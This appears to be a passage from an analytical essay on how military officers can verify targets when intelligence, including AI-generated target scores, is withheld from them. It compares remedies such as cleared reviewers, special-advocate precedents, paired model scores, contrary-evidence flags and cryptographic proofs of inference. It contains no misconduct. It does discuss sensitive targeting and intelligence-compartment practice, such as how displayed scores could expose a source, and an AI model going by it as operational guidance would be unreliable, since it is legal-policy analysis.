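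The officer should still question the folder's contents. Voss lists what an approver needs to know, including when someone last located the target, how they identified it, what the attack would do to civilians, and how certain the analyst is and why. Approvers who do not have the answers must press for them before deciding. The Dutch investigators were lenient with the officers who did not question old intelligence at Mosul, but a court that took the ICRC's "serious check" literally might be less lenient.

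An officer who can see that evidence is missing has less choice. Suppose the folder shows that the informant has never been inside the house, and refers to a second report that the officer is not allowed to read. The officer has a reason for doubt and must ask about it. An answer that the report exists but is closed does not resolve the doubt. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether the enemy is using a house for military purposes must presume that it is not being used that way.

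Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, who study the law of targeting, argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs varies with the value of the target and the likely harm to civilians. If fighters are firing from the house, the officer may have enough evidence without the closed report. If the strike can wait until next week, the officer should refer the question to someone who can read the report and has the authority to stop the attack. If nobody will answer and the remaining evidence is too weak, the officer should refuse to approve the strike.

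An officer might be sure that a house is a headquarters but have no information about the building next door. Reading the withheld report might not help, in which case the officer would need to ask for surveillance instead. Similarly, the information missing at Hawija was the quantity of explosives.

A machine score of 91 per cent, given without reasons, is the weakest of the three. The law sets no percentage above which a target is military, and the score does not show how many sources it is based on or how old they are. A high probability that the house is a headquarters also does not help the officer judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

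Recent legal work on AI decision support mostly concludes that such systems are lawful if people use them properly. Schmitt took this position in a 2024 article on Israel's targeting software. The ICRC has argued that people must make the legal judgements themselves and should check a system's output against other information. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo warned in a 2025 article on AI in the targeting cycle that fast, opaque systems can weaken the precautions the law requires. Much of this writing is about software that nobody can explain. Inputs withheld from an approver are different because someone else in the same government may be able to check them.

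An officer could therefore lawfully give weight to an unexplained score if a cleared reviewer had examined the inputs, or if drone video independently supported it. Without either, the officer has probably not done everything feasible to verify the house, unless there was no time to do more. A good record in similar cases would make the score more credible but would not show whether the data on this house were out of date. If an old database entry was behind the strike on the school at Minab, the government could hardly argue that newer information was unavailable, because satellite images showing the wall were publicly available.

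Referring a decision upward helps only if the superior can find out more. An American officer's commander may be able to get someone admitted to the compartment. A Dutch officer's superiors in The Hague cannot read a NOFORN report either, though a minister can press the American government to release it. If the Americans refuse, the officer still has to decide on the evidence the Netherlands has. The coalition may give the target to another country, but the Dutch still cannot lawfully attack a house they have not adequately verified.

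## Ways to show approvers more, or to check on their behalf

A government that wants its officers to verify targets properly can let them see more of the evidence, or have someone with the right clearances check it for them. If a program produced the nomination, the government can also have the program calculate how much the nomination depends on evidence the approver is not allowed to see.

The house in Mill Street is a useful test of these remedies. An approver who reads only its target folder does not learn that both sources were the same guard, how old the information was, what the contrary evidence was, or how directly the electrician knew.

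### Admitting the approver

An officer who could read both the electrician's original report and the intercepted calls would have a fair chance of noticing all four problems, but getting access in time is difficult. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) gives security staff 15 business days to clear certain senior officials for a new programme, even those whose job is to see everything. An officer who applies after a nomination arrives will usually be too late, so officers need to be given access when they take up the post.

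Admitting approvers to a compartment means more people learn the secret. A headquarters that works day and night might need six approvers, and if they rotate every six months, twelve people a year would have to join each compartment. If a programme's managers expect it to support one strike a year, they have good reason to refuse.

Foreign officers need an exception before they can be shown more. The United States has procedures for granting exceptions, since FAS lists guidance from 2014 on emergency disclosure to foreigners and on release to senior foreign officials. The third-party rule would still apply to a report from another ally. Even with access to all 300 inputs behind a machine-generated nomination, an officer will not have time to open most of them.

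### Writing reports for release from the start

Agencies usually write the secret report first and cut it down later. They could instead start with a version for wide readership and put details about the source in a restricted annex. ODNI's *ICPG 403.1* sets criteria for which American intelligence may go to foreign partners, and a writer could apply them before starting a report.

A standard form would help. It could record the month of the original observation, whether the source saw the event or heard about it, and whether the report contains any contrary evidence. For Mill Street the answers might be "January", "secondhand" and "some signs that the occupants have changed". None of these answers mentions an electrician, a yard or a washing line, although the service would still have to consider whether the last one narrowed down who had been near the house.

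The form could not show that the electrician and the calls shared a source, because neither agency knew this. It would also take analysts' time on every report, including the many no approver will ever need.

### Letting staff discover that a report exists

Nobody can ask for a report without knowing it exists. Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the outgoing director of national intelligence signed in January 2009, addresses this problem within the American agencies by separating discovering a report from reading it. Agencies have a "responsibility to provide" information, and their staff have a "responsibility to discover" and a "responsibility to request" whatever might help their work, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Information Sharing and Audit Data*.

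Someone who finds a relevant report in a catalogue can request it from the report's steward, the official who controls it. Under the ODNI guidance, the steward must accept the requester's account of their job as proof of a need to know, unless specific information contradicts it. A steward who refuses must explain in writing, with specific facts, why the risk significantly outweighs the need, or which legal restriction prevents sharing. This is a substantial change, because elsewhere in the system the requester has to justify access.

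The appeal rules allow up to 40 business days before a dispute reaches the director of national intelligence. The steward has ten days to explain a refusal, and the requester's side has five to decide whether to contest it. Review boards from the two agencies then have seven days to settle the dispute and three to forward it, and a senior group has 15 to complete the file. Requesters can ask for a faster review when lives are at stake, but the guidance sets no deadline for one. A headquarters could still use the appeal process before a campaign to settle what its staff may learn about a whole class of reports.

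The rules cover intelligence staff, so a commander would probably have to ask through those staff, and a Dutch red card holder could not use the process at all. Agencies may also exempt data from discovery if revealing it to other agencies could compromise a source, as Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) reported. ODNI's *ICD 504*, a directive from June 2024, requires agencies to catalogue all their data but lets them keep exempt data in a separate inventory. A search can therefore return nothing even when a report exists. For example, a report that a family had moved into the house might be exempt because only one person could have seen them, so sharing it could identify the source.

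ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* still lists the 2009 rules. The review boards must record how many requests they receive and what happens to them, but these figures do not appear to be public. Discovery also suits stored reports better than live video. At Baghuz, someone would have had to list the high-definition feed while the drone was still overhead.

### Labels on each piece of data

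If a Dutch officer is not allowed to read one of the twenty paragraphs in a target folder, that restriction can keep the officer from reading the other nineteen. If every paragraph and image has its own machine-readable label, a computer can show the officer those nineteen without anyone preparing a separate version.

NATO's STANAG 4774 sets out how to write a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to attach it to the data. Isode (2026), a company that sells software for these labels, explains that a digital signature lets the recipient check that the label is valid, that it belongs to this item and that nobody has altered the item since. The signature can usually also confirm who issued the data. The Zero Trust Data Format also encrypts each item and packages it with its access rules. Readers get the key only if their nationality, clearance and other attributes satisfy those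 rules.

NATO includes both standards in its specifications for the networks that members build together for a mission. The US National Security Agency named the Zero Trust Data Format in a guideline on network security, according to *Trusted Data Format Highlighted as Interoperability Standard* (2026), a press release from Virtru, which sells data protection software. These endorsements do not show how many targeting systems use the labels.

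The labels could also carry more than access rules. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) aims to keep any descriptive information attached to data throughout its life, including when it passes between organizations. A service could attach the date of observation and the word "secondhand" in the same way, and both would stay with the record when an analyst copied it or a program read it. If an old database entry did contribute to the strike on the school at Minab, an attached date might have prompted someone to look at a newer picture.

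Labelling takes a lot of work. NSA's *Data Pillar* starts with an inventory of an organization's data, because nobody can label records they have not found. A computer also enforces a wrong label as strictly as a right one. Designers have to decide what an officer sees in place of a paragraph they are not allowed to read. If the system leaves no gap, the nineteen paragraphs the officer can read look like the complete folder. A combined score takes on the restrictions of all its inputs, so labelling each input does not make the score any easier to release.

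### A cleared reviewer

When the approver can't have access, someone else can read everything and report only a judgement. The United States already trusts a few officials with most of the access this would require. The sensitive review boards that settle disputes under Directive 501 consist of senior staff cleared for all information, including reports exempt from discovery, unless the director restricts their access. They can ask for a report on behalf of a particular colleague. The boards decide who may read what, but they do not assess targets.

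A reviewer of targets could answer the same four questions about every nomination:

- Do any of the sources overlap, with each other or with something the approver can see?
- When did someone last observe the target?
- Does any evidence point the other way?
- Did the main source see it or hear about it?

For Mill Street, the reviewer would report overlapping sources, an old, secondhand claim, and signs of a family. That report tells the officer far more than "concur", and the officer could refuse the strike without learning that an electrician was involved. A reviewer who has to answer specific questions will also find it harder to approve a file without reading it.

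The officer should also brief the reviewer. Security rules limit what a cleared reviewer may tell the officer, but they usually allow the officer to share information with the reviewer. A reviewer who has read about the washing line may learn a lot from a child's bicycle by the door in the morning's drone video, even if it means little to the officer.

Good reviewers would be scarce. At half an hour each, 200 nominations a day would take 100 hours, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts, all with access to the most sensitive files. A single disloyal reviewer could do as much damage as Aldrich Ames. In a coalition, the Dutch government might not trust an American reviewer when a Dutch officer has to make the decision. The Americans could give access to one Dutch reviewer who promised not to pass on what the files contained. That would expose their sources to one more person instead of a whole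 detachment. The Danish intelligence officer in Qatar did part of this job with much less access.

### What special advocates showed

British courts have used a similar arrangement since a 1997 law created special advocates for deportation appeals involving national security. The government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a security-cleared lawyer, the special advocate, who represents the appellant's interests in closed hearings the appellant cannot attend. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the procedure to ordinary civil claims.

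Under the original rules, special advocates could take no further instructions from the person they represented once they had seen the secret evidence, as the London barristers' chambers QEB explains. In a 2007 case about a terrorism suspect, Lord Bingham pointed out how serious this was. *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) says clients normally tell their lawyers where a hostile witness is vulnerable, but here they could not. A suspect might have an innocent explanation for a meeting but never hear that the meeting was part of the case.

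Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that it was working as Parliament intended, although his terms of reference did not cover whether the procedure should exist. He noted that secret hearings often concern matters on which the claimant could not have given useful instructions anyway. The same would be true of many officers, who know nothing about the informant. But no damages claim had gone to trial under the Act, so the review offers little evidence of how often an advocate changes the result.

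The excluded side could send the advocate anything, but the advocate's replies needed clearance, which was a persistent problem. The advocates told Ouseley that officials missed a 24-hour target for routine requests and that their own contributions often arrived after the deadline. They also said officials were more likely to block optimistic comments about the claimant's chances than pessimistic ones, because the optimism revealed something about the secret evidence.

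A reviewer of targets could have the same trouble. If the reviewer can easily say "the evidence is sound" but must wait for clearance to say "I have doubts", the officer will hear mostly reassurance. Ouseley suggested drafting a standard letter that advocates could safely send. Fixed questions, with answers the agencies have cleared in advance, would also let a reviewer communicate safely. The government has less reason to restrict what a reviewer tells an officer, since the officer is on its side and already holds a clearance.

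Courts can also order the government to provide a gist, a summary of secret evidence that leaves out details that would be harmful to disclose. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. A government that will not disclose what the court requires may have to concede the point. Armed forces could adopt a similar rule for targets. If an agency would not state how old a report is and whether it is firsthand, the report would not count towards the nomination. Agencies would then have a reason to write good gists, though the force would lose some genuine targets when an agency still refused.

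Someone would need to enforce the rule. The special advocates complained that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to propose what could be released. The government blamed delays on excessive requests from the advocates, and Ouseley could not decide who was right.

He was clearer about resources, and urged the government to provide more training and support staff. By April 2024 the government had still not answered his recommendations, and 25 special advocates told the attorney general that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. The 25 were most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The Law Gazette reported that the government published its response at the end of May, the day before Parliament dissolved, and that it did little to satisfy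 them.

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts only 13 new applications to use the procedure in the year to June 2025, and says the courts now have enough cleared staff. In one older case, the Northern Irish police applied in January 2016 and the court gave its closed judgment in April 2025. Much of that kind of delay comes from litigation and would not affect a reviewer of targets. But the shortage of cleared people would affect a reviewer, because a headquarters could produce more target nominations in a day than the courts receive applications in a year.

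A proxy also needs independence from the agencies whose evidence they check. In January 2026, government legal staff entered a special advocate's office and took secret papers, some legally privileged, from her safe. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* reports that the instruction came from lawyers at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The judge declined to find that MI6 had acted for an improper purpose, but said the way staff retrieved the papers raised serious concerns. There was never any basis for suggesting that the advocate had behaved improperly.

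She had used papers from one case in another. The judge ruled that advocates normally may not do this, but may ask the court's permission to use what they know from one case to show that the government has withheld something in another. Reviewers of targets should be free to use what they learn from one file when checking another, without asking permission. A main benefit of having the same person read many files is that they may remember an informant who was wrong about a different house.

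### Two scores for one house

For a machine-generated nomination, the program could calculate two scores, one from all its inputs and one from only those the approver may read. Take a house that scores 0.92 with everything and 0.55 with releasable reports alone. Converting the scores to odds shows how much the restricted reports contribute:

- all reports: 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5
- releasable reports only: 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 1.22
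- contribution of the restricted reports: 11.5 / 1.22 ≈ 9.4

If the scores are accurate and the restricted reports are independent of the other evidence, those reports multiply the odds by about nine. The officer learns that the visible evidence is only slightly better than a coin toss, and that the case for a strike depends on reports they cannot read. If the scores were instead 0.92 with the restricted reports and 0.88 without them, the officer could judge most of the case themselves.

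The gap does not show whether the restricted evidence is one excellent photograph or ten rumours, or how old it is. If the program has counted the guard twice, the restricted calls add nothing and the correct figure is 0.55.

When calculating the lower score, the program has to treat a withheld report as unknown. If it takes missing calls to mean that nobody at the house made any, it will score the house too low and exaggerate the gap.

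Showing two scores can also expose a source. An enemy spy in the coalition headquarters might see both scores for forty houses and find that they match for thirty-nine. For the house in Mill Street, one score jumps from 0.55 to 0.92 on the morning of 15 March, while the releasable score stays the same. The spy's group asks who did something unusual at that house on 14 March, and finds that a guard made a long phone call. The group can then guess that the call was intercepted, even though the spy has not seen the transcript.

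Security staff could reduce the risk by updating the scores once a week, showing them only for houses already under consideration and replacing the numbers with a phrase such as "depends mainly on restricted evidence". Each of these steps also makes the comparison less useful. Still, an officer who sees weak video and a score of 0.92 can already guess that the score rests on strong evidence. Ouseley similarly found it hard to see how special advocates' general view of a case could reveal more than the government's own settlement offer did.

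### Contrary evidence and referral

The two scores can be identical even when the restricted reports matter. Suppose the Americans also hold a NOFORN report that a family rented the house in February, which divides the odds by 9.4. This exactly cancels the effect of the calls, so the house scores 0.55 with or without the restricted reports. The officer would conclude that those reports were unimportant, although they contain the strongest evidence on both sides.

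A flag for contrary evidence would solve this. The program would remove each restricted report in turn and check whether the score rises. Without the report about the family, the score would rise from 0.55 to 0.92, so the program would alert the officer that restricted evidence had lowered the score. There is a precedent in the British deportation appeals, where a practice note requires the government to disclose material that helps the other side, even when the government cannot rely on that material because of its origin.

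The flag can miss ten weak reports that together make a strong case, because removing any one of them barely changes the score. It also cannot detect a report in a compartment that does not feed the program, so the absence of a flag does not prove that there is no contrary evidence. If the flag appears on every second nomination, officers will learn to ignore it. Agencies may resist it because every flag requires the officer to ask them questions.

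Under a referral rule, the officer could take that question to a reviewer cleared to read the hidden reports. The rule would cover nominations that rest mainly on those reports, meaning that they multiply the odds by more than the visible ones do. If the house had a 20 per cent chance of being a headquarters (odds of 0.25) before the program used any reports, the visible reports multiplied the odds by about 4.9 and the hidden ones by 9.4. That nomination would therefore go to the reviewer. Any nomination with a flag should go to the reviewer too, because the calculation fails when hidden reports cancel each other out.

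The rule would save reviewers time by sending them only the nominations that the approver cannot check. But if most nominations depend on restricted reports, the reviewers will still have to check most of them. Commanders under pressure might then raise the threshold for referral to shorten the queue. Approvers should also keep their veto over referred nominations.

### Cryptographic proofs

A Dutch officer who receives scores of 0.92 and 0.55 has to trust that the Americans calculated them as described. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. It lets one party show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the private data used in it.

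The Americans would first give the Dutch a separate commitment for the model and for each report. A commitment is a short code that cannot later be matched to a different file. The program would then calculate the score and produce a proof, which the officer's computer would check against the commitments. A valid proof would show that the committed model calculated 0.92 from the committed reports, and that nobody had typed in a higher number. A second proof could show that the same model calculated 0.55 without the restricted reports. The commitment to the model matters because, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out, a basic proof shows only that some private set of model weights produces the output.

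The proof would be just as valid if the electrician had invented the whole story. A proof could be designed to show that the date on a report was later than 1 March without revealing the date, but it would rely on whatever date someone had entered. It would not detect that the two sources were the same guard, and it would not hide what the scores reveal.

In 2026 the technology works on language models in the laboratory, but producing a proof takes minutes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds to prove one run of the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a text of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The large version took about 526 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a different method, on a model with seven billion parameters, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Such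 a delay might be acceptable for a planned strike, but not for a strike on a missile launcher on a road.

Faster methods have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one that takes about six milliseconds to commit to a calculation and 12 to check it, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights and internal values. An intelligence agency would want to know whether these could reveal anything about the reports. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many computers can share the work, and checking a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the layers, but this was a single run with test settings unsuitable for real use.

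Researchers are also working on proofs of how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the parts of the calculation it covers takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Such methods might eventually let an ally confirm what data a model learned from, which is one of the questions that NATO's Paul Lynch, quoted by Wentling, wants members to settle.

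No public evidence shows that any armed force uses such proofs for target nominations. They would be most useful between allies who suspected each other of altering results. Nothing suggests that anyone altered results at Hawija or Mosul, where investigators found gaps and mistakes in the intelligence itself. A proof would not have revealed those errors, because it confirms only that the program processed the intelligence correctly.

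### How the remedies compare

The table shows which of the four losses each remedy could repair if it worked as intended.

| Remedy | Shared sources | Age | Contrary evidence | Directness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit the approver | Yes, if they read all the reports | Yes | Yes, within the compartments they join | Yes |
| Write reports for release | Rarely, as each writer knows only their own source | Yes | Partly, as details may identify the source | Yes |
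| Let staff discover reports | Only if they then get access | Sometimes, from the catalogue entry | Only if they then get access | Only if they then get access |
| Label each item | No | Yes, if the label includes the date | No | Yes, if the label includes it |
| Cleared reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory gist | Only if the writer can compare sources | Yes | Yes, if the rule requires it | Yes |
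| Two scores | No | No | Only if the full score is lower | No |
| Contrary-evidence flag | No | No | Yes, if the program has the report | No |
| Referral rule | Yes, for the cases it refers | Yes, for the cases it refers | Yes, for the cases it refers | Yes, for the cases it refers |
| Cryptographic proof | No | Only the date on record | No | No |
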